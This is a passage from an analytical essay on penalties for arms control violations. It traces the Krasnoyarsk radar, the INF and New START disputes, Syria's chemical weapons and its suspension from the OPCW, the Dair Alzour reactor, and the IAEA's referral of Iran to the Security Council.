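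Gorbachev gave way in September 1989 and promised President George H. W. Bush in a letter that he would dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later his foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, told the Soviet legislature that the radar was a "clear violation". Demolition was slow, and in 1992 Washington agreed to let Russia keep part of the buildings for a furniture factory. By February 1993 the receiver building had gone from nineteen stories to five.

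The United States had imposed almost no penalty. There is no evidence that it considered economic sanctions. In 1988 the Defense Department wanted to declare a material breach, as a possible first step toward ending the ABM Treaty, but the State Department objected and Reagan never declared one. In 1986 he had stopped observing the limits of SALT II, an unratified 1979 treaty on strategic weapons, and sped up a cruise missile program, but he was responding to Soviet violations in general.

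Washington also only partly held to its one threat about future agreements. In March 1987 Reagan called compliance with past agreements an "essential prerequisite" for new ones, but in December he signed the INF Treaty with the radar still standing. Washington held out longer on START, saying in August 1988 that it could not conclude the treaty while the radar existed. Moscow conceded thirteen months later, and by 1990 Washington was asking only for reasonable progress on the demolition. Koch and colleagues give most of the credit to six years of unwavering demands at the highest level, and the rest to Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West and more control over his own military.

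### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

The INF Treaty banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, but allowed missiles launched from ships and aircraft. Inspectors watched the two sides destroy the banned missiles and kept visiting for ten more years, until 2001. After that, each side had to rely on its own intelligence to detect violations.

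In July 2014 the State Department accused Russia of having tested a banned ground-launched cruise missile. It gave few details, and Moscow complained that the charge was too vague to answer. American officials did not publicly identify the missile as the 9M729 until late 2017. A year later the director of national intelligence, Dan Coats, explained how Russia had disguised the tests. Russia first fired the missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for tests of missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then fired the same missile from a truck over less than 500 kilometers. Each test looked legal on its own, but together they allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

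Russia said the 9M729 could fly no farther than 480 kilometers, and in January 2019 it displayed the missile's launch canister to foreign officers. The Americans stayed away because a static display could not show the missile's range. Russia's main countercharge concerned the American missile defense base in Romania, whose launchers are a land version of those that warships use to fire Tomahawk cruise missiles. Moscow also objected to American armed drones and to the target missiles used in missile defense tests. Washington denied that any of these broke the treaty and said the launchers in Romania were not equipped to fire Tomahawks.

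For three years after accusing Russia of violating the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, the United States responded mostly with words. In December 2017 the Trump administration restricted exports to two Russian companies involved in the missile program and began research on a missile of its own, which the treaty allowed as long as the United States did not test it. In December 2018 the administration declared Russia in material breach and gave it sixty days to comply. In February 2019 the United States suspended its obligations and gave notice of withdrawal, and Russia suspended its own obligations within a day. The treaty ended on 2 August 2019.

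Russia kept the missile. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile from the type of launcher Moscow had complained about, and Russian officials treated the test as proof that their complaint was justified. The legal survey *Nuclear Disarmament and Arms Control* concludes that the lack of binding limits on such missiles has harmed security in Europe.

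The withdrawal is also hard to describe as purely enforcement. American officials complained that China, which never joined the treaty, had built a large force of the banned missiles, and some officials would have wanted to leave even if Russia had complied.

### New START, from halted inspections to expiry

New START took effect in 2011. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and it provided for eighteen inspections a year and regular exchanges of data. The two governments paused inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. When the United States tried to resume them in August 2022, six months after Russia invaded Ukraine, Russia declared all its sites temporarily exempt.

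According to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), a legal digest, Russia said American visa and travel restrictions kept its inspectors from flying to the United States, so only the Americans could have carried out inspections. Washington replied that nothing was stopping the Russian inspectors from coming. In November Russia also called off a meeting of the joint commission four days before it was due to start, blaming the state of relations between the two countries.

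In January 2023 the State Department found Russia in breach of New START for refusing inspections and failing to hold a required meeting. It did not find that Russia had exceeded the treaty's limits. Russia's latest declaration listed 1,549 warheads, one below the maximum, but the department warned that the lack of inspections threatened its ability to verify the warhead limit, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

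Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation on 21 February. His foreign ministry accused the United States of a material breach, including a violation of the numerical limits. It also said Washington was trying to inflict a "strategic defeat" on Russia, and called this a fundamental change of circumstances since the signing. The Vienna Convention recognizes such a change as a ground for suspending a treaty, but only if it radically transforms the obligations still to be performed. A state also may not rely on a change that resulted from its own breach of an obligation to the other party, and the United States could blame the collapse in relations on the invasion of Ukraine. Despite the suspension, Russia promised to stay within the numerical limits.

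Washington called Russia's suspension of New START legally invalid and took countermeasures rather than suspend the treaty too. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) lists four. In March the United States withheld its twice-yearly data on nuclear forces. From 1 June it also stopped reporting the location and status of its missiles and launchers, revoked the visas of Russian inspectors, and withheld flight data from missile tests. It warned Russia in advance and offered to reverse the measures if Russia returned to compliance.

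These measures were mild, and most matched steps Russia had already taken. The United States stayed within the central limits, kept announcing missile launches under a separate 1988 agreement, and published its overall totals in May. The two governments talked in late May, and a State Department official quoted in the Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* said Moscow "refused to change their current course".

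New START allowed only one extension, which the parties had used in 2021. Putin offered to keep observing the limits after the treaty expired, but Donald Trump turned the offer down. The treaty ended on 5 February 2026, and for the first time in decades no treaty limited US and Russian strategic arsenals. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to avoid drastic steps for six months.

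Each side blames the other for what has happened since. Secretary of State Marco Rubio wants a "new era" of arms control that includes China. Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed American nuclear ambitions for the treaty's end, according to *New START Treaty Not Extended* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. In September the Kremlin said that talks should have begun "yesterday", according to DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'* (2026). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported no timetable and no plans for arms control talks. As of December there are still no negotiations, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear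 Disarmament?* (2026).

### Why only the radar came down

Gorbachev needed calmer relations and a new treaty, START, to cut military spending. Washington could withhold START without giving up any protection it already had. Putin wanted much less from arms control. In 2013 Russia showed little interest in Barack Obama's proposal to cut deployed warheads by up to a third. By 2023 Moscow wanted Washington above all to stop supporting Ukraine, and the Biden administration refused to do so in exchange for inspections.

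The radar was also easy to see, and the Soviet Union could do without it, since it had never gone into operation. The 9M729 was a working, truck-mounted missile, and the dispute was about its range, which satellite photographs cannot show. Putin had complained as early as 2007 that Russia's neighbors could build intermediate-range missiles while Russia could not. To comply with New START, Russia only had to let inspectors in, not dismantle a weapon, but doing so during the war in Ukraine would have meant treating the United States, Ukraine's main arms supplier, as a normal partner.

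Better relations only partly explain the Soviet concession, because the same leaders went on denying the biological weapons program in those years. Washington had not made that program a condition of START. The contrast suggests that the link to START helped, even though Washington applied it loosely. It does not show that the same pressure would have made Moscow give up a weapon its military badly wanted.

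### The limit of reciprocity

A government has good reason to answer a breach in kind, because obeying a treaty that its rival is breaking gives the rival an advantage. The United States observed the INF Treaty for five years after accusing Russia of violating it, while Russia prepared and deployed the banned missile. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, defended the New START countermeasures on these grounds, saying they would deny Russia the benefits of a treaty it refused to obey.

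Ending a treaty in response to a violation protects the injured party but gives the violator little reason to return to compliance. As Fred Iklé pointed out, it only restores the old balance. This hurts a violator that still values the other side's restraint, but one that wants to be free of the treaty gets what it wanted, and the other side takes the blame for formally ending it.

Reciprocity also takes away the benefits the treaty was meant to provide. After June 2023 each side knew less about the other's forces, and the United States still had no inspections. Exceeding the warhead limits, the next step, would have put real pressure on Moscow but would also have ended the restraint that Washington was trying to save. A party to a US-China agreement to limit AI training would face the same problem if it could respond to cheating only by resuming its own training.

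## Syria and the loss of rights in the chemical weapons treaty

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can take away a violator's vote while the ban stays in force for everyone, including the violator. Washington and Moscow had no such penalty in their treaties with each other. Members have used it once, against Syria in April 2021, seven years after Syrian helicopters began dropping chlorine on rebel-held towns.

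### The steps of Article XII

The procedure starts when the OPCW's Executive Council asks a state to correct a breach by a set date. If the state misses the date, the Council can recommend that the Conference of the States Parties "restrict or suspend" the state's rights and privileges until it complies with the convention. Expulsion is not an option, since it would free the state from the ban and from inspections, which is what a determined violator would want.

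The Conference can take heavier measures even when a state has not missed a deadline. It can recommend collective measures, such as trade restrictions, and in especially grave cases it must refer the matter to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council, though the Security Council has no duty to respond. If the case is also urgent, the Executive Council can refer it to them directly.

### A threat of force and a disarmament deal

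On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. They killed more than 1,400 people, according to US intelligence and rights groups cited in Daily Sabah's *Syria arrests ex-Assad era general over 2013 chemical attack*. The attack violated the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of chemical weapons but has no inspectors and no penalties. It did not violate the Chemical Weapons Convention, because Syria had not joined. UN inspectors already in Damascus confirmed the use of sarin, but they had no mandate to say who had fired the rockets.

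President Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a "red line" a year earlier, and the United States now prepared missile strikes. The British House of Commons voted against taking part, and on 31 August Obama asked Congress to authorize the strikes, which it seemed unlikely to do. On 9 September Secretary of State John Kerry remarked that President Bashar al-Assad could avoid an attack by handing over all his chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea within hours. Kerry and the Russian foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, agreed on a plan in Geneva on 14 September, the day Syria submitted its accession to the convention.

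On 27 September the OPCW's Executive Council adopted a schedule for destroying the weapons, and the Security Council made it binding in resolution 2118. The Security Council also decided to impose measures under Chapter VII if Syria failed to comply or if anyone in Syria used chemical weapons. This penalty was not automatic, because the resolution specified no measures and imposing any would require another resolution, which Russia could veto.

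Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and ingredients. It missed several deadlines, but the last containers left the port of Latakia on 23 June 2014. An American crew neutralized about 600 tonnes, including the most dangerous chemicals, aboard a ship in the Mediterranean, and commercial plants in four countries handled most of the rest. All the declared chemicals that left Syria have since been destroyed (OPCW, 2026). Inspectors have also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities on Syria's original list, according to a later report (OPCW, 2026).

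The American threat of strikes achieved more than any other penalty or threat in the Syrian case. Nine months later, a government fighting for its survival had given up most of its chemical arsenal. The threat worked even though Obama might have been unable to carry it out, perhaps because Assad and Russia could not be sure of that. It was most effective before the deal, because once ships were loading the chemicals, a new threat of strikes would have endangered their removal.

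### Chlorine, sarin and the vetoes

The chlorine attacks began in April 2014, while ships were still collecting the chemical agents Syria had declared. Chlorine is a common industrial chemical with uses such as purifying water, and Syria did not have to surrender its civilian supply, but using it as a weapon breaches the convention. Uzumcu (2016), who then headed the OPCW, recalled that a fact-finding mission the organization set up that month found "compelling confirmation" that someone had used a toxic chemical, most likely chlorine, "systematically and repeatedly" in northern villages. The mission had no authority to identify who was responsible.

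In August 2015 the Security Council, with Russia's support, created the Joint Investigative Mechanism, a UN-OPCW body, to identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed Syrian forces for three attacks in 2014 and 2015, and later blamed Syria for the sarin attack of 4 April 2017 on the town of Khan Shaykhun. It also attributed attacks to the Islamic State group.

Russia and China prevented any UN penalty. In February 2017 they vetoed a resolution that would have sanctioned people and companies linked to the chemical program and banned the sale of helicopters to the Syrian government. Between 24 October and 17 November 2017, Russia ended the investigation by vetoing three resolutions to extend the joint body's mandate, the last of which would have extended it by only thirty days. The first veto came two days before the investigators issued their finding on Khan Shaykhun.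 Russia objected that the investigators had not visited the town and could not vouch for the handling of the samples.

The United States and the European Union imposed their own sanctions. In April 2017 the United States froze any American assets of 271 employees of the Syrian government center that developed chemical weapons, though probably few of them had any.

### The missile strikes of 2017 and 2018

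Three days after the attack on Khan Shaykhun, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at Shayrat, the airbase from which it said the Syrian bomber had flown. Aircraft were taking off from the base again within about a day, and chemical attacks continued. In February 2018 a Syrian helicopter dropped chlorine on the town of Saraqib, according to OPCW investigators, and on 7 April chlorine killed 43 people in Douma, near Damascus. A week later the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at a research center in Damascus and two sites near Homs.

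The Security Council had authorized neither operation, and Syria had not attacked any of the three countries. Britain argued that international law permits limited force to prevent a humanitarian catastrophe, a doctrine that few other governments accept. The United States never published a full justification under international law.

The 2017 strike plainly failed to change Syria's conduct. There is a better case that the 2018 strikes did, because OPCW investigators have not attributed any later attack to Syrian forces, although the United States accused them of using chlorine again in May 2019. But Assad also had less reason to use gas after April 2018. The day after the attack, the rebels in Douma agreed to leave, and within a few months the government had recaptured most of the other besieged areas. If chlorine helped Assad take a town that had held out for years, he could accept losing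 some buildings and aircraft in return.

### Naming the attacker without the Security Council

Since Russia could block any new UN investigation, Britain and its allies went to the OPCW, where no state has a veto. On 27 June 2018 a special session of the Conference voted 82 to 24 to have the organization's own staff identify the perpetrators of chemical attacks in Syria. The team formed for this task, the Investigation and Identification Team, began work the following year. It could examine any case in which the fact-finding mission had found that chemical weapons were likely used and the joint UN-OPCW body had not issued a report.

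The team's first report, in April 2020, covered three attacks on the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The OPCW's *Addressing the Possession and Use of Chemical Weapons* (2021), the text of the later suspension decision, summarizes the findings. Su-22 jets from Shayrat air base dropped bombs containing sarin on 24 March, affecting at least 16 people, and again on 30 March, affecting at least 60. On 25 March a helicopter dropped a cylinder that broke through the roof of the town's hospital and released chlorine, affecting at least 30 people. The team concluded that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria was responsible, which is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would use.

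The finding that Syria's air force dropped a few sarin bombs in 2017 was also evidence of an undeclared program. Syria had said that it had declared all its sarin and the means to make it, and that the OPCW had overseen their destruction. If its air force used sarin in 2017, Syria had either hidden some or made more.

Russia disputed the team's right to exist as well as its methods. In a May 2021 debate, summarized in the United Nations' *Syria Must Declare All Chemical Warfare Agents Produced at Former Production Facility*, the Russian delegate complained that investigators had never gone to Saraqib, the subject of the team's second report. He also said that the White Helmets, a rescue organization in rebel-held areas, had gathered the evidence and supplied half the witnesses. India, which was not one of Syria's protectors, also said the second report was not impartial and objective enough.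 The lack of access was a real weakness, but Syria was largely to blame because it had not cooperated with the team or given it the access that resolution 2118 required. Rejecting findings for lack of access would give violators a reason to refuse it.

### The vote of April 2021

On 9 July 2020 the Executive Council gave Syria ninety days to declare where it had made and stored the weapons used at Ltamenah, declare any chemical weapons it still had, and resolve the open questions about its original declaration. The decision needed 28 votes and passed by 29 to 3, with nine abstentions. In October the director-general, Fernando Arias, reported that Syria had done none of these things.

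France, supported by 46 member states, then proposed the suspension. *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations* (Quinn and Masterson, 2021) reports that talks on a text acceptable to everyone failed, and that the Conference adopted the proposal on 21 April 2021 by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. It was the first suspension since the OPCW's creation in 1997. Abstentions did not count, so the proposal needed 68 of the 102 votes cast and passed easily. But the other 91 of the convention's 193 members had abstained or stayed away, as Vietnam's delegate later pointed out in the Security Council.

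Syria lost its vote in the Conference and the Executive Council, and it could no longer stand for election to the Council or hold any office in the organization. It could still attend meetings and submit documents, and it still had to declare its weapons, admit inspectors and destroy what they found. The suspension was to last until the director-general reported that Syria had done everything the Council had demanded in July 2020.

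| Step under the convention | Use against Syria | Time since the first chlorine attacks of April 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Request with a deadline | 9 July 2020 | 6 years, 3 months |
| Suspension of rights | 21 April 2021 | 7 years |
| Recommended collective measures | 30 November 2023 | 9 years, 7 months |

The formal procedure took only nine months from the request to the suspension. The long delay came earlier, while governments looked to the Security Council for a response and then had to create an investigating body that Russia could not close. If the treaty had had its own attribution team from the start, its members might have acted years sooner. They would still have needed two thirds of the Executive Council, and the 2020 motion passed with only one vote more than it needed.

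The suspension did not bring Syria into compliance. Syria kept its remaining weapons hidden and refused a visa to the leading expert on the OPCW team examining its declaration, which delayed their consultations for about two years. Niger had warned in the May debate that taking away Syria's rights could damage already difficult cooperation. But Syria had been obstructing the same team long before the vote, so the suspension may only have given it a new excuse. Confirmed chemical attacks had also stopped before the suspension, so it does not explain their absence after 2021.

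The last step came in November 2023, when the Conference found that Syria still possessed undeclared weapons and recommended collective measures. According to OPCW (2023), 48 countries proposed the decision, which aimed to restrict chemical transfers to Syria and support investigations. It passed by 69 votes to 10, with 45 abstentions. Western governments already restricted such exports. Russia and Iran, Assad's main backers, voted against the decision and were not obliged to follow it.

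### A symbolic penalty or a defense of the ban

L'Orient Today's *Syria regains its voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* calls the suspension "largely symbolic", though also a political signal. This fairly describes the effect on Syria, since Assad depended on Russian aircraft and Iranian-backed fighters, and a vote in The Hague mattered little by comparison. Britain, which supported the suspension, described it as "minimal and proportionate". Mexico's delegate accepted the investigators' impartiality but opposed excluding any party, because "all are needed at the negotiation table".

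Supporters of the suspension mainly gave reasons other than changing Assad's mind. Arias said that by acting, the Conference had restated its "ethical commitment to uphold the norm" against chemical weapons. There was also a practical argument that a government that had gassed its own citizens should not help decide the budget and powers of the organization investigating it. The vote also put on record, with the support of 87 governments, that the attacks had happened and who was responsible, and Russia, which had vetoed many other measures, could not veto this one.

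The case for the norm is plausible but, like any claim about deterrence, hard to test. No other government has since used chemical weapons as openly as Syria did. But in 2024 the United States accused Russia, which had been the main critic of Syria's suspension, of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops. Losing voting rights in the OPCW seems unlikely to deter a government that expects to gain militarily from chemical weapons. It may matter more to governments that care about their standing, but few of those are tempted to use such weapons.

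### How Russia lost its own seat

Russia suffered a similar loss in November 2023, though no one invoked Article XII. Its term on the Executive Council was ending, and it needed votes from the full membership to stay. Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania won the Eastern European seats, and Russia lost its place on the council for the first time since joining the convention in 1997.

States already had long-standing grievances against Russia. Britain had blamed it for using the nerve agent Novichok in Salisbury in 2018. Quinn and Masterson record that at the April 2021 Conference, 58 states condemned the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny on Russian territory. Still, no one had managed to open a formal non-compliance case. An election requires no finding of non-compliance and no deadline, and because the ballot is secret, members can vote against a powerful state without having to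 defend their choice.

In one way Russia lost more than Syria had, since a seat on the small Executive Council is worth far more than a single vote in the Conference. But Russia kept its vote in the Conference and the right to run again. It was also losing elections in UN bodies because of its invasion of Ukraine, so this defeat was probably more a judgment on the war than on chemical weapons. Other members had no reason to think Russia could win the seat back by answering questions about Novichok, and Russia had no incentive to answer them.

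### What inspectors found after Assad

Rebels overthrew Assad on 8 December 2024. Fadel Abdulghany, who heads the Syrian Network for Human Rights, a monitoring group, points out in *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* that the change of government did not cancel Syria's obligations. The new authorities wanted to meet these obligations. Arias visited Damascus in February 2025, and from March OPCW teams visited declared and suspected sites, took samples and interviewed former weapons experts. They obtained documents that the old government had withheld for more than a decade. In October the OPCW re-established a continuous presence in Syria.

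Assad's government had declared 26 chemical weapons locations, but the OPCW believed there were about 100 more, according to Taha's *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog* (2026). In May 2026 the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical munitions, Newsday reported. In June Syria amended its declaration to add a production facility, a chemical used in making nerve agents, empty munitions and two storage sites, according to a September briefing to the Security Council recorded in the United Nations' *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). The American delegate said that the munitions included bombs and rockets similar to those used at Khan Shaykhun and Ghouta.

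In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria since 2014. In November the OPCW's new director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference that there had been "important progress", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Two days later Syria announced that it had destroyed a first chemical missile under OPCW verification, according to Shatta's report for the state news agency, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques* (2026).

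Work at the sites has been dangerous and sometimes impossible. Syria's ambassador told the Security Council that repeated Israeli attacks had forced visits to be cancelled and at times stopped operations completely. Money is also a constraint, and Abdulghany cites an OPCW estimate that the mission will need about 12.3 million euros in additional funds for 2027.

For years, OPCW staff refused to certify Assad's declaration as complete, despite Russian pressure to close the case. The declaration was in fact missing a production facility and a stock of munitions. Russia welcomed the new cooperation but told the Security Council that the matter could have ended much earlier if OPCW staff had acted in good faith, a claim the discoveries contradict.

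### Restoring the rights early

Under the 2021 decision, Syria should have regained its rights only after completing all the measures demanded of Assad, which it had not done. According to Abdulghany, 19 of the 26 issues that OPCW staff had raised about Syria's declaration were still open as of 29 June 2026.

The members instead changed the condition for restoring Syria's rights. In October 2025 the Executive Council approved faster destruction of any weapons found and blamed the former regime for "more than 11 years of obstruction" (the OPCW's *Expedited On-Site Destruction of Any Remnants of Chemical Weapons* (2025)). It also encouraged the Conference to revisit the suspension if progress continued. In November the Conference let the Executive Council decide when to restore the rights, "taking into account any progress made", and stated that this decision set no precedent (the OPCW's *Reinstatement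 of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025)). On 9 July 2026, six years after the original ninety-day request, the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus. Sixty-seven countries had sponsored the proposal.

Restoring Syria's vote early was a sensible bargain. The new government had inherited the weapons without a full record of where they were, and many of its supporters had been among the victims. Settling every question first could have taken years, and withholding the vote until then could have penalized the people who were helping to answer them. The inspectors lost nothing, because Syria's duties and their right of access remained in place.

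The members had set a precise condition for lifting the penalty, then dropped it when it became inconvenient, though this time for a good reason. A future violator with more allies might hope for the same treatment after a few gestures of cooperation, whatever the text says about precedent. The penalty also probably did little to make the new authorities cooperate, since they had begun to do so long before they were offered their rights back. They had much larger reasons, including the hope of ending Syria's isolation. As with the Soviet biological program, compliance improved after the government that had broken the treaty was gone.

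### Prosecuting the people responsible

Suspension penalizes a state but may have little effect on the officials who ordered an attack. The convention leaves criminal punishment to its members, each of which must criminalize the banned activities under its own law. The OPCW can pass evidence to investigators but cannot try anyone.

While Assad ruled, no Syrian court would act, and Syria had not joined the International Criminal Court (ICC). Only the Security Council could have given the ICC jurisdiction, and Russia and China vetoed an attempt to do so in 2014, as EJIL: Talk!'s *Twelve Years On* recounts. In 2016 the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, created a body to collect and preserve evidence of crimes in Syria. Open Society Justice Initiative's *The OPCW Provides the Next Opening for States to Advance Accountability* notes that this body can investigate but not prosecute.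 That left prosecution to national courts in countries such as France, Germany and Sweden, which can try some grave crimes committed abroad.

French judges issued a warrant for Assad's arrest in November 2023 over the Ghouta attack. France's highest court annulled it on 25 July 2025 because Assad was still president when the judges issued it and therefore had immunity, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *One step forward and one step back in the pursuit of justice* (2025). The court made no exception for war crimes or crimes against humanity. But its presiding judge said that judges could issue new warrants now that Assad was out of office, as *France's top court annuls arrest warrant against Syria's Assad* reports. Foreign courts that recognize this immunity cannot prosecute rulers while they are in office, which gives rulers who fear prosecution another reason to stay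 in power.

Syrian courts have begun to try former officials. According to Alzoubi's *Syria* (2026), they have charged several dozen people with serious crimes committed under Assad and during the transition. On 11 August 2026, a Damascus court sentenced Assad, his brother Maher and others to death in absentia for war crimes and crimes against humanity (Associated Press, *Former Syrian President Assad sentenced to death in absentia*, 2026). Assad is in Moscow. The convictions did not concern chemical weapons, since the crimes dated from 2011 (New Lines Magazine, *Syrian Torture Survivors Respond to Death Sentences for Assad and Others*, 2026).

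Some people who want Assad punished have criticized the verdict. Human Rights Watch (2026) questioned whether the Syrian legal system can deliver independent and impartial justice. Just Security's *A Sentence in Damascus and An Accused in Moscow* objected above all to imposing the death penalty on a defendant tried in his absence.

Chemical weapons cases are at an earlier stage. In May 2026 Syria arrested a former general over the Ghouta attack, and in September its ambassador told the Security Council that the country was preparing its first court hearing on the use of such weapons. Abdulghany (2026) argues in *Syria on the Road to Trials of Chemical Weapons Use* that prosecutors should charge a detainee only if they can identify a specific incident and evidence. OPCW reports will provide only part of what prosecutors need, because a report that traces a bomb to an air force unit does not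 prove which officer chose the target or knew what the bomb contained. Destroying the remaining weapons could also destroy evidence, so Abdulghany wants inspectors to document the sites and preserve samples first.

### The reactor at Dair Alzour

Syria's nuclear case was shorter and achieved even less. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour, in the eastern desert. In April 2008 the United States said the building had been a nearly finished reactor, built with North Korean help and suited to producing plutonium. Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until 2018.

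Syria had told the IAEA nothing about the building. By the time inspectors visited in June 2008, Syria had cleared the ruins and put up a new structure on the site. The inspectors still found particles of processed uranium. Syria said these came from the Israeli missiles, which the agency thought unlikely, and refused to let the inspectors return. Mohamed ElBaradei, the IAEA's director-general, criticized Israel for bombing before the agency could investigate and the United States for withholding its intelligence.

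In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. On 9 June its Board voted 17 to 6, with 11 abstentions, to find Syria in non-compliance and report it to the Security Council. Russia and China voted against. Fewer than half of the Board's 35 members supported the referral, but it needed only a simple majority of those voting.

The Security Council discussed the matter in July 2011 and took no action. Russia and China argued that a reactor destroyed almost four years earlier did not threaten international peace. Their argument had some basis, since Chapter VII requires the Council to identify a threat, but their reasoning would also excuse any violator whose secret plant someone else had already bombed. The Council could at least have ordered Syria to admit inspectors to three other sites that the IAEA suspected were linked to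 the reactor.

The bombing had destroyed the reactor and most of the evidence within minutes, and it had also removed most of the urgency. The questions about the three other sites stayed open until Assad fell. After gaining access, the IAEA reported in 2025 that samples from one of those sites contained uranium particles. Inspectors had first visited Dair Alzour seventeen years earlier.

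## Iran from 2002 to 2015, referral and sanctions

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, announced that Iran was building secret nuclear facilities near Natanz and Arak. The IAEA Board referred Iran to the Security Council three and a half years later. The Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006, but Iran did not lose a large share of its oil exports until 2012. It accepted long-term limits on its nuclear program only in July 2015, when it had about 19,000 centrifuges, up from fewer than 200 in 2003.

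Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need uranium enriched to 3 to 5 percent and bombs need about 90 percent, but the same centrifuges can produce both. Natanz was an enrichment plant, and the reactor Iran planned at Arak was of a type well suited to making plutonium, the other material for bombs. The NPT allows such facilities if they are for peaceful use and under inspection. Iran's violation was hiding nuclear material and experiments from the inspectors for eighteen years.

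### How a case reaches the Security Council

Under Article XII.C of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report violations to the director general, who passes the reports to the Board. If the Board finds a violation, it must report the finding to the Security Council and call on the state to remedy the violation "forthwith". Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, notes that the Board can make the finding, the report and the call together or one at a time. The Board can withdraw nuclear assistance only if the state then fails to correct the problem within a reasonable time.

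Another clause, Article III.B.4, requires the agency to notify the Security Council of questions within the Council's competence, such as a possible threat to peace. The agency can do so without a finding of non-compliance.

The safeguards agreements that the agency signs with each country are less strict than the Statute. According to Trevor Findlay's study of non-compliance reporting for Harvard's Belfer Center, they require the director general only to give the Board "relevant information". The agreements also oblige the Board to give the accused state every reasonable opportunity to reassure it. Governments could cite the Statute to argue for a quick referral, or the safeguards agreement to argue for more talks.

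The agency's reports on Iran added to the uncertainty. In November 2003 the director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported that Iran had concealed many activities and had committed "breaches" of its obligations. He avoided the word "non-compliance", which the United States could have used to demand an immediate referral. The agency's lawyers had told him that the two terms meant the same thing and that he could use either. When the Board found Iran in non-compliance two years later, ElBaradei told an Iranian interviewer, in a transcript published by the IAEA, that the decision was the Board's to make.

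### Why the Board waited

ElBaradei first reported Iran's violations to the Board in June 2003. In September the Board gave Iran until the end of October to declare its enrichment work and admit inspectors, and called on it to suspend enrichment. On 21 October the foreign ministers of France, Germany and the United Kingdom reached a deal in Tehran under which Iran would suspend enrichment and sign the Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors more information and access to more places. In return, the ministers said that the Board should be able to resolve the matter itself. Goldschmidt, who then headed the IAEA's safeguards department, considers these promises the main reason the Board did not refer Iran that November.

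The deal soon began to break down. The Board rebuked Iran for poor cooperation in June 2004, and Iran resumed making centrifuge parts. In November 2004 the three European governments negotiated a tighter suspension, the Paris Agreement, and in return agreed not to support a referral while talks continued. The Board again put off a finding. For the first half of 2005 it received only spoken updates on Iran, apparently to give the agreement time to work.

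Board members had other reasons for waiting. *Averting Catastrophe* (Kittrie, 2007) cites three that Goldschmidt had given. Many governments insisted there was no proof of a link to nuclear weapons, although the IAEA had neither the authority nor the means to prove one in time. Some feared that a referral would help the United States justify attacking Iran, as it had recently attacked Iraq. Others expected Russia and China to veto any penalty, which would show Iran that the Security Council could do nothing.

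In August 2005 Iran restarted its uranium conversion plant at Isfahan, which makes the gas that centrifuges need, and the Europeans stopped negotiating. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. Its resolution, reproduced in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards, September 24, 2005* (2005), based the finding on violations that ElBaradei had reported in November 2003. The Board put off deciding when to make the referral. China and Russia had opposed an immediate referral, and removing it from the draft persuaded them to abstain. The *U.S. Statement to the IAEA Board of Governors on Iran Resolution* (2006) said that Washington and others held back in September and November to give Iran another chance at diplomacy.

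Russia used the time to offer Iran a share in an enrichment plant on Russian soil. But in January 2006 Iran broke the agency's seals at Natanz and resumed work on centrifuges. Kerr's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* describes the compromise that followed, in which Russia and China agreed to report Iran and the Western governments agreed that the Security Council would not act until after the Board's March meeting. On 4 February the Board voted for referral by 27 to 3, with Cuba, Syria and Venezuela against and five abstentions, according to Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006).

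Kittrie, a former State Department lawyer, argues that the delay violated the Statute. Goldschmidt also thought the Board should have reported Iran in 2003, but without a finding it had no duty to do so. The delay after September 2005 is harder to defend because the Board had made the finding by then. However, Goldschmidt points out that the Statute sets no time limit for reporting a finding.

Iran ran few centrifuges during the talks, and it voluntarily applied the Additional Protocol from December 2003 to February 2006, according to the IAEA (2025). The inspections revealed much of what the agency later knew. But Iran also finished the Isfahan plant in this period, and one of its negotiators boasted that the talks had given it time to do so. In response to the referral, Iran stopped applying the protocol within days and had the agency remove cameras and seals that the basic safeguards agreement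 did not require. In April 2006 it announced that it had enriched uranium to reactor grade.

### Cutting nuclear assistance

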